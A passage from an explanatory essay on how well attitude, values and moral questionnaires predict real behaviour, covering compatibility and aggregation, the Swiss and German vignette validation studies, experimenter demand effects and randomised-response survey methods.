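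A study by Linn from this period seems to be especially strong evidence against predicting behaviour from questionnaires. According to the psychologist Kruglanski, Linn asked white women whether they would agree to be photographed with a black man and have the photograph widely distributed, and later made what seemed to be a real request. The two responses disagreed in 59% of cases, most often among women who had earlier expressed more positive attitudes. The higher rate among these women is less informative than it seems, because those who had agreed to every use of the photograph could only become less willing, so they had more room to contradict themselves.

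Because people might lie to look good, psychologists also tried disguised questionnaires and physical measures such as heart rate and sweating, which are harder to fake. Few studies tested whether these predicted behaviour better, and those that did found that ordinary questionnaires did better. Lying may still have contributed to the results above, but using measures that were harder to fake didn't improve prediction.

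The main fault in Wicker's evidence was that most of the studies tested whether a broad attitude predicted one rather odd act. In one, researchers measured white participants' attitudes to African Americans, then recorded whether they signed a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or white person sign or refuse. A participant who disliked black people might still have signed because they wanted the library to stay open longer.

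### Matching the question to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein describe any behaviour by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. In their example, a person enrols (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) the next time it runs (time). Under their *principle of compatibility*, a question should predict a behaviour well if it specifies the same four elements, or leaves the same ones open. Their review of existing studies, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), found strong correlations only where at least the action and the target matched.

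Kraus (1995) provided better evidence in a meta-analysis of eight studies that varied the compatibility between the attitude and behaviour measures and held everything else constant. Attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes to its target. If half of all people hold the favourable attitude and half perform the act, a correlation of 0.54 means that 77% of those in favour would perform it, and a correlation of 0.13 means that about 57% would.

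The principle explains some of the differences between studies. In one study, general attitudes to the church had a median correlation of only 0.19 with acts such as attending services and giving money. In another, attitudes to using birth control had a median correlation of 0.68 with using it. Pregnant women's attitudes to breastfeeding correlated at 0.67 with how they said they had fed their babies six weeks after the birth.

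Many of these higher figures depend on people's reports of their own behaviour. A woman who thinks breastfeeding is best may remember, or admit to, fewer bottle feeds than she gave. The same problem could affect the studies of exercise and illegal drugs, where the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.58.

Compatibility also has a drawback for measuring values. The more closely a question matches one act, the more it becomes a forecast of that act and the less its answers can tell us about anything else. "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" specifies no action, context or time, so it should predict any single act badly. The trolley problem does specify an action, but hardly anyone will ever have the chance to perform it. Bostyn and his colleagues used it to predict what students would do about mice, which changed the victims, the harm and the setting.

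Trolley problems are also far from most people's experience, which seems to weaken prediction further. In a study by Regan and Fazio, people rated how interesting they found five kinds of puzzle and were then free to play with them. The ratings correlated with two measures of what people chose at 0.51 and 0.54 among those who had already tried the puzzles, but at only 0.22 and 0.20 among those who had only seen solved examples.

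Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have a personal stake in the issue. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed compulsory exam and then gave them chances to oppose it. The correlations between attitudes and single actions, such as signing a petition, were 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least and 0.60 to 0.74 among the third it would affect most.

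### Adding up many acts

A researcher who wants to keep a general question can measure a wider range of behaviour instead. Two people may think equally well of their church, but one gives money and the other organises the picnic. A researcher who recorded only donations would wrongly conclude that the second person's attitude has no effect on behaviour. Louis Thurstone, who developed some of the earliest attitude scales, pointed this out in 1931.

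In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and whether they had done each of 100 religious things. The attitude scores generally predicted any single behaviour poorly, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the reported total. Sivacek and Crano instead recorded what students did or pledged to do. The students' attitudes correlated at 0.34 to 0.43 with the three single actions and at 0.60 with a scale combining them.

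The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein made a similar argument about traits in papers from 1979 onward. What people do on one day poorly predicts what they do on the next, but averages over many days are much more stable because the effects of mood, distraction and chance tend to cancel out.

A standard formula describes how much they matter. The *reliability* of a measure is the correlation one would expect between two equally good measurements of the same thing. If one act has a reliability of 0.3, what people do on one occasion has a correlation of 0.3 with what they do on another occasion of the same kind. Then

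observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour)

The true correlation is the one we would see if we measured both the value and the tendency to act on it without error. Random errors add variation to the questionnaire scores and the behaviour scores that the two don't share, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one. This is called *attenuation*.

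Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single act has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.24. If researchers record *k* acts instead of one, the reliability of the total is

k × 0.3 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.3]

which is 3/3.7, or about 0.81, for ten acts. The observed correlation then rises to 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.81), or about 0.40. The last column of the table gives the number of people a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

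| Acts recorded | Reliability of the total | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | about 130 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.34 | about 70 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.40 | about 45 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.43 | about 40 |

Most of the gain in correlation comes from the first ten acts. Even an unlimited number would raise the correlation only to 0.45, because the questionnaire also has measurement error.

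Ajzen and colleagues point out that recording many acts has benefits beyond reliability. Suppose someone wants to measure discrimination against mentally ill people. Watching a landlord turn down ten of them would measure his letting decisions reliably, but discrimination also includes refusing to hire or befriend them. The acts therefore have to be varied as well as numerous, but the formula assumes that they all measure the same tendency.

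### What a null result from one act can show

Wicker's ceiling of about 0.30 seems compatible with a fairly strong link between values and conduct. Such a link should produce a correlation of only 0.24 with a single act, which many studies were probably too small to detect.

With the reliabilities above, a true correlation of 0.5 would have had a good chance of producing a significant result in the mouse experiment, which recorded 192 single button presses. A true correlation of 0.3 would have appeared as about 0.15, with a roughly even chance of being detected. A null result from one act is some evidence against a strong link, but very little against a moderate one. The assumed reliability of 0.3 may be too high for such choices, since about a third of participants changed theirs when Bostyn's team repeated the dilemma with human volunteers.

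This defence of questionnaires applies only to predicting a person's general tendency. Correcting for unreliable behaviour does not improve predictions of what that person will do on one occasion, for which the correlation is still 0.24.

Researchers can also use the formula to explain away almost any weak correlation if they are free to guess the reliability of the behaviour. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.15 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The corrected correlation is about 0.24 if the behaviour has a reliability of 0.5, but about 0.53 if it has a reliability of 0.1. Researchers who attribute a weak result to unreliable behaviour should therefore have measured that reliability, which usually means observing the same people more than once.

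Corey's cheating study is the hardest of the early results to explain away. Neither aggregation nor compatibility easily explains the result, because his students had several opportunities to cheat and he asked about their attitudes to cheating rather than to honesty in general. One small study can't settle much, but this one concerned moral behaviour that the students had reason to hide.

### What moral and values questionnaires achieve

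Most of the evidence for values questionnaires compares scores with reports of behaviour. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's scores on Schwartz's values with how often they did things that express each value, as reported by the people themselves in one study and by their partners or peers in others. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Power, hedonism, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and benevolence, conformity, security and achievement only marginally.

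Benevolence's low place in this order is a problem for anyone interested in morality, since it is the value closest to everyday kindness. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms weaken the link between benevolence and behaviour. Nearly everyone is under pressure to help their friends and family, so people who don't much care about benevolence help too. There is less pressure to go skydiving, so the people who do it are mostly those who value excitement. Consistent with this, Ajzen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 466 correlations in which attitudes predicted behaviour less well when there was more social pressure to perform it.

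Evidence for the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is plentiful but mostly concerns politics. Kivikangas and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Foundations and Political Orientation*, combined data from more than 200,000 people and confirmed that conservatives generally score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. But such studies usually measure political orientation by asking people to place themselves on a scale from left to right. A correlation with these self-ratings supports the questionnaire's construct validity, but it doesn't show whether someone with a high care score would stop to help an injured stranger.

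Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel show that how well a questionnaire seems to predict behaviour can depend greatly on whether the behaviour is reported or observed. For *Ethicists' and Nonethicists' Responsiveness to Student E-mails* (2013), they asked ethics professors, other philosophers and professors in other fields about failing to answer students' emails consistently. Between 83% and 85% of each group said this was morally bad, and most professors claimed to answer at least 95% of such emails. Rust and Schwitzgebel then sent them three emails that seemed to come from students.

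Professors who condemned ignoring emails more strongly also claimed to answer more of them, especially if they were ethicists. But their moral views did not correlate significantly with how many of the three emails the researchers sent them they answered, and even their claims about their own behaviour correlated only weakly at best. Self-reports alone would have suggested that professors act on their moral views.

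There were only three emails and most professors agreed about the norm, so the correlation between moral views and behaviour probably looks somewhat weaker than it is here too. But that doesn't explain why the same views did correlate with self-reports. Professors who want to appear consistent, or believe they are, can produce that correlation by reporting behaviour that matches their views, even if they answer no more emails than their colleagues.

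*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) extended the comparison to eight moral issues. Among ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the differences between the groups in eating it were too small to rule out chance. Ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views better than other professors' did on voting, but worse on giving to charity.

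### Swiss citizenship votes

Many social scientists need only effect agreement, because they use vignettes to find out which features of a situation influence a decision. In a *factorial survey*, they randomly vary the details of a vignette, such as a job applicant's education, and estimate how much each detail changes the answers.

Until 2003, some Swiss towns put immigrants' applications for citizenship to a secret vote. Voters received a leaflet describing seven attributes of each applicant, including age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration. These leaflets were in effect vignettes with real consequences. In 2014, 1,979 citizens of the same towns were surveyed about invented applicants with the same seven attributes. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares the answers of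 those who said they had voted in such referendums with the results of the old votes.

In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers tried five ways of asking about the invented applicants. Some respondents read a paragraph about one or two applicants, and others saw the details in a table, called a *conjoint* design. A separate sample, mainly of students, also answered the version in which respondents had to choose one of two applicants.

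| Survey design | Average error in effects (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real rejection votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Table, two applicants, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Student sample, must choose one | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

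The last column compares the share of votes against each real applicant with the rejection predicted from the survey. The highest possible correlation with these attributes was 0.58, so the best design came fairly close to that limit.

The average errors make all the designs look more accurate than they were, because most of the 21 effects were near zero in the real votes. When respondents read a paragraph about one applicant, origin had no detectable effect on their answers. This design failed to detect the most important fact about the votes, the effect of origin, yet its average error was only 4 points. It was also the design most like the leaflets, and it is the usual form of a moral vignette.

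Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Respondents can accept every applicant without thinking, which makes every attribute look unimportant. Among those who read about one applicant at a time in a paragraph, 72% did this, compared with 56% of those who saw two at a time in a table.

Even the best survey design predicted that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. A town that used the survey to forecast its votes would have expected far too few rejections, though it would have known which applicants were most at risk.

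### German job applications

The same method failed in Germany. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to an online survey, where 480 of them each judged eight very similar applicants, knowing that the applicants were invented.

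| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7 points | no detectable effect |
| Effect of having dropped out of university | +3 points (not significant) | −5 points |

This is almost the reverse of the Swiss result. The overall levels were close (although the mix of applicants differed), but the effects did not match. An employer's answers did not reveal discrimination that was easy to find in the replies to real applications.

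The survey worked no better for education, although Forster and Neugebauer had expected it to, since employers can openly prefer one qualification to another. The results also didn't improve when the researchers looked only at employers who seemed less inclined to give flattering answers, who took longer over the survey or who valued surveys more.

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the two experiments were too different to compare. They used different names and photographs, and the survey included applicants with weaker qualifications, and with both better and worse grades, than those in the field experiment. By his count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey judgements concerned applicants with the same combination of grades, social background and education as the field applicants. The surveyed employers also knew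 that the researchers could identify them.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that a survey can never fully copy a real application, and that employers would have become suspicious if they had seen the same applicants again. They also show that accounting for individual names or photographs leaves the estimated effects almost unchanged. Schimke and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Too Soon to Dismiss?* and found that the original results did not hold in every check and that the effects varied between occupations.

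Pickett is right that these differences could have changed the results, particularly for education, where an applicant's appeal depends on who else is applying. They explain the missing discrimination less convincingly, because it would be a strange coincidence if small differences in photographs and grades had cancelled out a seven-point penalty. Respondents' knowledge that a researcher could identify them is a much better explanation, but that is a normal feature of surveys, so it doesn't justify using them to study discrimination by employers. In earlier work by Pager and Quillian, employers likewise said they were willing to hire ex-offenders but didn't show that willingness when ex-offenders applied.

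### Why the Swiss survey did better

Social norms alone can't explain why the Swiss survey succeeded and the German one failed, because both concerned discrimination against people of Turkish origin. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, propose that accuracy depends on the combination of social norms and how much acting demands of people. They reviewed 16 validation studies and found that vignettes often identified the right influences when norms were weak or acting demanded little, even if they overstated how often people would act. When norms were strong and acting demanded a lot, as in hiring, vignettes got both the influences and the frequency wrong. Möller and Petzold devised this explanation to fit existing results, so it still needs testing on new ones.

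The scheme fits the Swiss case if we consider how much the person deciding has to do or give up. Rejection mattered greatly to the applicant, but the voter only had to mark a ballot paper, which is almost the same act as marking an answer in a survey. In Ajzen and Fishbein's terms, the Swiss survey matched the real decision in its action as well as its target. An employer who invites someone to an interview, by contrast, has to give up time and may end up working with that person for years.

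The Swiss researchers also knew exactly what the voters had read about each applicant, whereas the German employers compared the fictitious applicants with real ones whom the researchers never saw. Sacrificial dilemmas resemble the hiring case in both respects, because pushing a man off a bridge is very different from ticking a box, and the vignette leaves out most of what a person on the bridge would see. Researchers also often present these dilemmas as single paragraphs to students, and in Switzerland both that format and student samples predicted the votes poorly.

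### Choosing questions that predict paid choices

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) describes the Global Preferences Survey, which measured patience, trust, altruism, willingness to take risks, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness in 80,000 people across 76 countries. Paying that many people to make real choices would have been too expensive, so the economist Armin Falk and his colleagues used a questionnaire. Before writing it, they looked for evidence of which questions predict behaviour. Most researchers look for such evidence only after they have written the questionnaire.

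They therefore began with about 400 students in Bonn, who answered many candidate questions and also made choices for real money. For each preference, they kept the questions that together best predicted those choices. For altruism, the students chose how much to give to charity. The two questions kept were how much of an unexpected €1,000 a person would donate to a good cause, and how willing they are to give to good causes without expecting anything in return.

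The €1,000 question probably predicts the paid choice well partly because both involve the same action and target. It is also a much more modest measure than a trolley problem or a statement about chastity, since it measures only altruism. Someone with strong moral convictions about honesty, loyalty or killing could score no higher than someone without them.

Selecting questions this way makes them look somewhat more predictive than they are. If researchers tried 30 useless questions on 400 people, the best of them would probably have a correlation of a little over 0.1 with the paid choice by chance. A fair estimate of how well the chosen questions predict that choice has to come from new participants.

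New participants would also help to show whether questions that predict behaviour among students in Bonn do so among farmers in Kenya. The poor results among Swiss students make that a large assumption. Worldwide, people with higher altruism scores more often report that they have donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger. But these are self-reports, like the professors' reports about their emails. When Falk and his colleagues selected the questions, they compared answers with paid choices only among the students in Bonn.

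## Answers shaped by what the researcher seems to want

The German employers who judged invented applicants knew that the researchers could identify them, which may be why their answers did not reveal discrimination. Even respondents with no reputation to protect can distort their answers by guessing what a study is about and trying to help the researchers.

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that indicate to participants what a study is meant to show. They include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, students who take the same test twice with a lecture in between know that someone expects a change. A *demand effect* is a change in responses caused by the participant's guess about what the researcher wants or expects.

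Orne thought that most student volunteers want the research to succeed, and noted that they often ask afterwards whether they ruined the experiment. He also suspected that obvious cues backfire, because participants who notice what the experimenter hopes for may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

### Three distortions in one answer

Suppose a researcher describes the maths test that Teper and her colleagues used, in which pressing the space bar reveals the answer, and asks students whether they would cheat. Some expect to cheat but say no to look honest. This is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If the survey is titled "Why good students cheat", others may guess that the researcher hopes to find cheating and say yes to help, which is a *demand effect*. Still others may say yes because they don't foresee how uneasy cheating would make them.

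Hypothetical bias is the gap between stated answers and real choices, whatever causes it. In a made-up example, 20% of students would really cheat. Failing to foresee the unease adds 20 percentage points to the share who say they would cheat, the wish to look honest takes away 15, and the title adds 5, so 30% say they would cheat and the hypothetical bias is 10 points. The title "Honesty at university" might subtract 5 points instead of adding them. The answers would then match behaviour exactly, even though all three distortions remained.

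The right remedy depends on the respondent's motive, because concealing the hypothesis doesn't help with respondents who want to look honest, and anonymity doesn't stop people from trying to help the researcher.

### Bounding the effect

Researchers can't observe how participants would have responded without guessing what the study was looking for. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) therefore tell one randomly chosen group that they expect a high response and another that they expect a low one. The average undistorted response should lie between the two groups' averages if participants tend to comply and their own guesses would influence them no more than these explicit statements do.

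Suppose people would give a stranger £4 out of £10 if they had no idea what the researcher wanted. In the model, their belief about what the researcher wants runs from −1 (certain it is low giving) to +1 (certain it is high giving), and each point towards +1 adds £1 to what they give. If the instructions hint at generosity and move the belief to 0.3, people give £4.30, and the researcher sees only that total.

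Write *h* for the strength of the hint and *t* for the strength of the announcement. Bayes' rule gives

belief after "we expect high giving" = (h + t) / (1 + ht)

belief after "we expect low giving" = (h − t) / (1 − ht)

If *t* is 0.6, the beliefs are 0.76 and −0.37, so the two groups give £4.76 and £3.63. The true £4 lies between them. If *t* is 0.2, the beliefs are 0.47 and 0.11, and the groups give £4.47 and £4.11. This range excludes the true value, even though it is narrower and looks more reassuring, because the announcement was too weak to cancel the hint.

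De Quidt and his co-authors applied the method to about 19,000 people online. For the weak signal, participants read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more (or less) than they normally would. For the strong signal, they read that they would "do us a favor" by giving more (or less). The eleven tasks included the dictator game, both roles in two other sharing games, a chance to lie about coin flips, investments, a choice between money now and money later, and tedious key-pressing with and without pay.

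| Task | Weak signals: low, high | Strong signals: low, high |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: cents given out of $1 | 32, 38 | 25, 43 |
| Trust game: cents returned to a partner who had sent money | 35, 40 | 29, 47 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest share of $1 accepted, in cents | 36, 41 | 34, 47 |
| Lying game: heads reported in ten flips, at 10 cents each | 5.3, 5.4 | 5.1, 6.1 |

Across all tasks, the gap between the low and high groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with weak signals and about 0.6 with strong ones. On a yes/no question that divides people evenly, a gap of 0.13 means roughly 47% of one group and 53% of the other say yes, and a gap of 0.6 means 35% and 65%.

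In the dictator game experiment with strong signals, the group that received no signal gave 28 cents. Asking people to give less lowered this by only 3 cents, while asking them to give more raised it by 15. In an investment task with no obvious moral side, the two requests moved people by similar amounts. People may therefore be more willing to please a researcher who wants them to be kind, though the evidence comes from only two tasks.

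The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researcher wants. When 999 people made the same choice twice, the second time with a strong signal of what the researcher wanted, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way.

The assumption that hidden demand is weaker than the weak signal is harder to check. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five earlier dictator-game studies. Four varied anonymity, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. The weak signals produced a difference of 17% and the strong ones 42%. The weak signals' range would thus have been slightly too narrow to cover the average effect in the earlier studies, although greater anonymity can change giving for reasons other than demand.

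### Tests in surveys and vignettes

Survey answers seem fairly resistant to what participants think the researcher wants. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. The materials included a job applicant's résumé with a name suggesting his race, and a description of a welfare recipient as unlucky. Telling participants the hypothesis had little effect on their answers. Even paying them to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers in that direction.

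In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) gave 2,254 people a dictator game, a moral dilemma vignette or an intervention meant to change their attitudes to a group. They told some participants the hypothesis. This changed what those participants thought the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers or choices. If the three experiments were about the same size, each could reliably detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a shift as small as the 0.13 that de Quidt and his co-authors found could easily have gone unnoticed.

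The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a less encouraging explanation for such results, Gaurav Sood's suggestion that demand effects are small because participants barely read the instructions. Some evidence supports him. In a nationally representative American sample, 65% of people failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more to de Quidt's signals. But 90% of de Quidt's main sample passed the same check, and the weak signals still had only modest effects. Woodley's participants also read the hypothesis closely enough to change their beliefs about it.

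Demand could matter for effect agreement if it differed between two versions of a question. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such a difference, using strong signals to push two conditions in opposite directions. In one task, people decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank, with or without a matching donation. Across three groups of participants, including 236 students, the signals never eliminated or reversed an expected difference. In the larger online samples, they sometimes created a difference where there should have been none.

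De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from the evidence so far that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This is reasonable for economic experiments that compare conditions, but researchers who measure values also need accurate levels and accurate rankings of people.

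### Small averages and moral questions

The average effect of 0.13 standard deviations may understate the problem for moral questions. The weak signals had effects of 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations in the dictator game and in the decisions about what to return or accept, but almost no effect on lying. Not all moral choices were easy to influence, then, but some of the most easily influenced choices concerned kindness and fairness.

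A null result can also mean that participants had already guessed what the researcher wanted. Suppose the hint in the invented example has a strength of 0.9, because the instructions make it obvious that the study is about kindness. People then give £4.90 without any announcement. Announcing that the researcher expects high giving, with a strength of 0.6, raises this to only £4.97. Comparing these two groups would show an effect of 7p and miss the 90p that the instructions had already added. Woodley's experiments compared participants who were given information with participants who weren't, so they could have this weakness. But participants' beliefs did change, so the hypothesis can't have been obvious to everyone.

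Small shifts also add up over a questionnaire. Suppose ten items correlate with one another at 0.3, and a wish to please the researcher raises the answer to each by 0.13 standard deviations. The total score rises by about 0.21 standard deviations, because the shifts all go in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel when researchers add up the answers.

Comparisons between people can mislead if some are keener to please the researcher than others. De Quidt and his co-authors found that strong signals moved women 0.15 standard deviations more than men, though they found no clear difference with weak signals. A questionnaire that strongly hinted that the researcher wanted caring answers could therefore exaggerate a difference in how much men and women care. The same problem could inflate a correlation between answers and acts. Someone eager to please might give kind answers in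 a questionnaire and behave kindly in the laboratory, but behave no better than others when no researcher is watching.

Finally, evidence that demand effects are small doesn't show that social desirability bias is small. Participants in these experiments learn what the researcher expects, but not what the researcher would think of them for their answers. Someone who ignores the hypothesis may still avoid an answer that sounds cruel.

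### Hiding the individual answer

Psychologists have tried to measure how much a person wants to look good. The best-known scale, which Crowne and Marlowe published in 1960, asks people whether they are always courteous or have never deliberately hurt anyone's feelings. Few people can truthfully claim this, so researchers treat a high score as a sign of exaggeration. But an unusually considerate person also gets a high score, so correcting for the score would penalise people whose good answers are true.

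Researchers can make embarrassing answers easier to give. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked graduates about their time at university and checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates who answered online reported more unflattering facts, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

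*Randomised response* goes further by hiding the truth about each person even from the researcher. Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965, and a simple later version uses a coin. Each respondent tosses it in private, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If *p* is the share of people whose true answer is yes, then

share saying yes = 1/2 + p/2

so *p* is twice the share saying yes, minus 1. If 62% say yes, the true rate is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24%.

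A respondent who says yes admits little, because yes is the true answer for only 24 of the 62 people in every 100 who give it (39%). A "no" proves innocence if everyone follows the rules. Innocent people who toss heads may therefore refuse to say yes, to avoid looking guilty. If a fifth of those who toss heads say no, the share of yes answers falls from 62% to 52%, and the estimate from 24% to 4%.

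The privacy the coin provides also makes estimates less precise. With 1,000 honest respondents and a true rate of 24%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for a direct question and about 6 points for the coin version. Matching the direct question's precision would take about five times as many people. The coin also weakens rank agreement. In this example, the answers people give correlate at only 0.44 with their true answers. If the true answers correlated at 0.3 with some act, the answers given would correlate at about 0.13 with it.

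In a *list experiment*, people report only how many statements apply to them. One randomly chosen group gets four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have given blood". The other group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept money that I knew belonged to someone else". If the first group reports an average of 1.80 and the second 2.04, about 24% of people have kept such money.

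The list method needs no coin, but anyone to whom all five statements apply has to admit to the sensitive one. It is also very imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of counts (a standard deviation of about 1), the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Careless answers also bias the estimate. People who choose a number at random average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, the same difference as if half of them had kept the money. If the true rate is 2% and a tenth of respondents answer at random, the estimate is nearly 7%.

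### When researchers could check the answers

Randomised response and the list experiment are of little use unless they get closer to the truth than a direct question. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) checked both techniques against the official result of a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi. Direct questioning underestimated the share of people who had voted against the measure. Both techniques came much closer to the real result, and randomised response was the more accurate.

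For *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), Höglinger and Jann let online workers play dice games in which they could cheat for money, and later asked them whether they had. The researchers knew who had cheated, so they could check each person's answer. None of the versions of randomised response they tried did substantially better than a direct question. One version led more cheaters to confess, but it also led more people who hadn't cheated to say they had. Researchers who checked only the total could have mistaken these false confessions for greater honesty.

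In *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that randomized response sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions, and even negative ones. Their experiments suggest this happens because people worry that an innocent "yes" will look like a confession.

List experiments have failed too. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (2022), Kuhn and Vivyan asked people in two countries whether they had voted and compared the answers with their actual turnout. People made so many mistakes on the lists that direct questions were more accurate overall, even though some people lied when asked directly.

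Survey techniques that conceal individual answers work best when many respondents have something to hide and understand the instructions. Most moral vignettes ask about opinions that people can state fairly safely, so these techniques may lose more in precision than they gain in honesty. They also don't reduce demand effects, because respondents who want to support the researcher's hypothesis can still do so in private.

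### Participants also guess when they act

Observing behaviour doesn't remove demand effects. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?" Others, whom he had first asked to take part in a short experiment, typically replied "Where?" to the same request.

Orne and his colleagues tried to find a task so pointless that participants would refuse to do it. They gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and took away their watches. Participants were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they still tended to continue for several hours. Asked why, they said they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. Orne tried these tasks on only three or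 four people at a time, but the results show how much people will do because they assume a researcher has a good reason for asking.

Orne's team ran a more careful experiment on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from normal sights and sounds, but left out the deprivation itself. Two groups spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, while the other had no button and was told it was a control group. On 13 of 14 measures taken from earlier sensory deprivation research, the groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted. The equipment and the explanation had changed how people performed as well as what they said about themselves.

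A student in the mouse experiment who wanted to be helpful could have pressed the button because that is the obvious thing to do with a button in an experiment, whether or not they believed the shocks were real. This might partly explain why more students pressed the button than said they would. Bostyn and his colleagues could have tested this by telling some students that they expected people to press the button, and others that they expected people to leave it alone.

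Real payment doesn't necessarily protect an experiment from this bias either. De Quidt and his co-authors randomly made some choices hypothetical and paid for others, and participants responded to the signals by about the same amount in both cases. But the sums were only about a dollar, and in the key-pressing task strong signals had much less effect on people who earned a bonus than on those who didn't.

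A close match between hypothetical and real choices may have more than one explanation. Orne suggested describing an experiment in full to people who would not take part, and asking them to respond as if they had. If their responses resembled those of real participants, he reasoned, demand characteristics, the cues about what a study is for, might explain the real results. FeldmanHall's near-real version was similar. Participants went through the whole procedure with imaginary money and kept about as much as the real Deciders. People may predict themselves well when they have enough detail, or both groups may have responded to the same cues.

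A gap between an answer and an act is better evidence against the answer if people didn't know that anyone was studying the act. The ethics professors thought the emails came from students, and the German employers thought the applications came from people who wanted a job. Neither group was performing for a researcher when they acted, so that can't explain why their answers failed to predict their behaviour. The students in the mouse experiment, however, knew throughout that a psychologist was watching.

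## Why grave moral choices cannot be tested directly, and whether they need to be

Researchers have compared moral questionnaires with donations, replies to emails and decisions about shocking mice. They have never compared them with the choice in the trolley problem, because they would have to let people die. This suggests an argument that such questionnaires can never do their job:

1. A values questionnaire is useful only if its scores tell us how people will act.
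2. Only an experiment with real stakes can show whether they do.
3. Researchers can't ethically create such stakes for grave choices, and using mice, mild shocks or small sums of money changes the choice.
4. So nobody can validate a values questionnaire for grave choices, where it matters most.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it means only that we can't find out whether the scores predict grave choices, not that they fail to predict them.

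Researchers could present a grave choice without killing anybody by deceiving participants into believing that a life is at stake. But Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people whom researchers have deceived stay suspicious for months, and experimental economists have prohibited deception since the 1990s. Participants would probably also find a staged killing harder to believe than a staged shock, since they know that no university would allow a real killing. Those who did believe it would feel that they had caused a death, which is a harm in itself.

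### Does a questionnaire have to predict behaviour?

One commentary on the mouse experiment compares trolley dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is useful for studying vision, though it doesn't predict who has good eyesight. Similarly, even if everybody approved of flipping the switch and disapproved of pushing the man, psychologists could still study why the two cases feel different. For example, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, approve of pushing more often than other people do, as predicted by the theory that emotion drives the usual disapproval.

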